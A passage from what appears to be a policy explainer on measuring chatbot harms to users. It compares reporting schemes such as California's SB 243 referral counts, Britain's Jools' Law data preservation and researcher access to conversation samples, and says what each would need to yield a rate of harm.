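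Companies would need a common definition of an event, or those that report most conscientiously would appear the most dangerous. They would also have to preserve the log as soon as they received a report. Even then, a register of reports couldn't produce a rate on its own. The table shows what the register and the other schemes would need.

| Scheme | What it produces | What it would need to yield a rate |
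|---|---|---|
| Reports from users and families | Accounts of suspected harm | Number of users and the share of affected people who report |
| Mandatory reports from companies | Serious events known to the company | A common definition, number of users and an estimate of events the company never hears about |
| SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals | Number of users referred, total users and the accuracy of the detection system |
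| Preserved data after a child's death | Records of individual cases | Similar records for a comparison group |
| Researcher access | A sample of conversations | Random sampling, a code for each user and information about what happened offline |

California's count of referrals would be easy to improve. If a company reports 60,000 referrals in a year, they could have gone to 60,000 different people, or to 600 people who each received 100, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. California could ask companies to report how many people were referred and how many users they have in total, and to have an outsider check a sample of conversations for missed cases.

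Giving researchers access to a random sample of conversations comes closest to showing how often a behaviour occurs, because the sample includes conversations that nobody complained about. The European rules on access to platform data don't clearly cover chatbots, so researchers mostly depend on companies' own programmes. To estimate how many people a chatbot harmed, researchers would also have to follow a random sample of consenting users over time, using surveys or medical records as well as logs.

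Britain's preserved data could help researchers study harms that are too rare for such a sample, but Jools' Law may leave out the most useful comparison. In the January 2026 debate, Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, objected that preserving data after every child's death would include children who died of cancer or in road accidents (Parallel Parliament). That objection is sensible if the data is only for investigating each death, but for research those children would be a natural comparison group. If children who died by suicide had received far more harmful content or chatbot replies than children of the same age who died in accidents, that would be evidence of a link that no single inquest can provide. Researchers would still have to account for the possibility that depressed children seek out such material, and Parliament would have to give them access to records that the law now preserves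 only for coroners.
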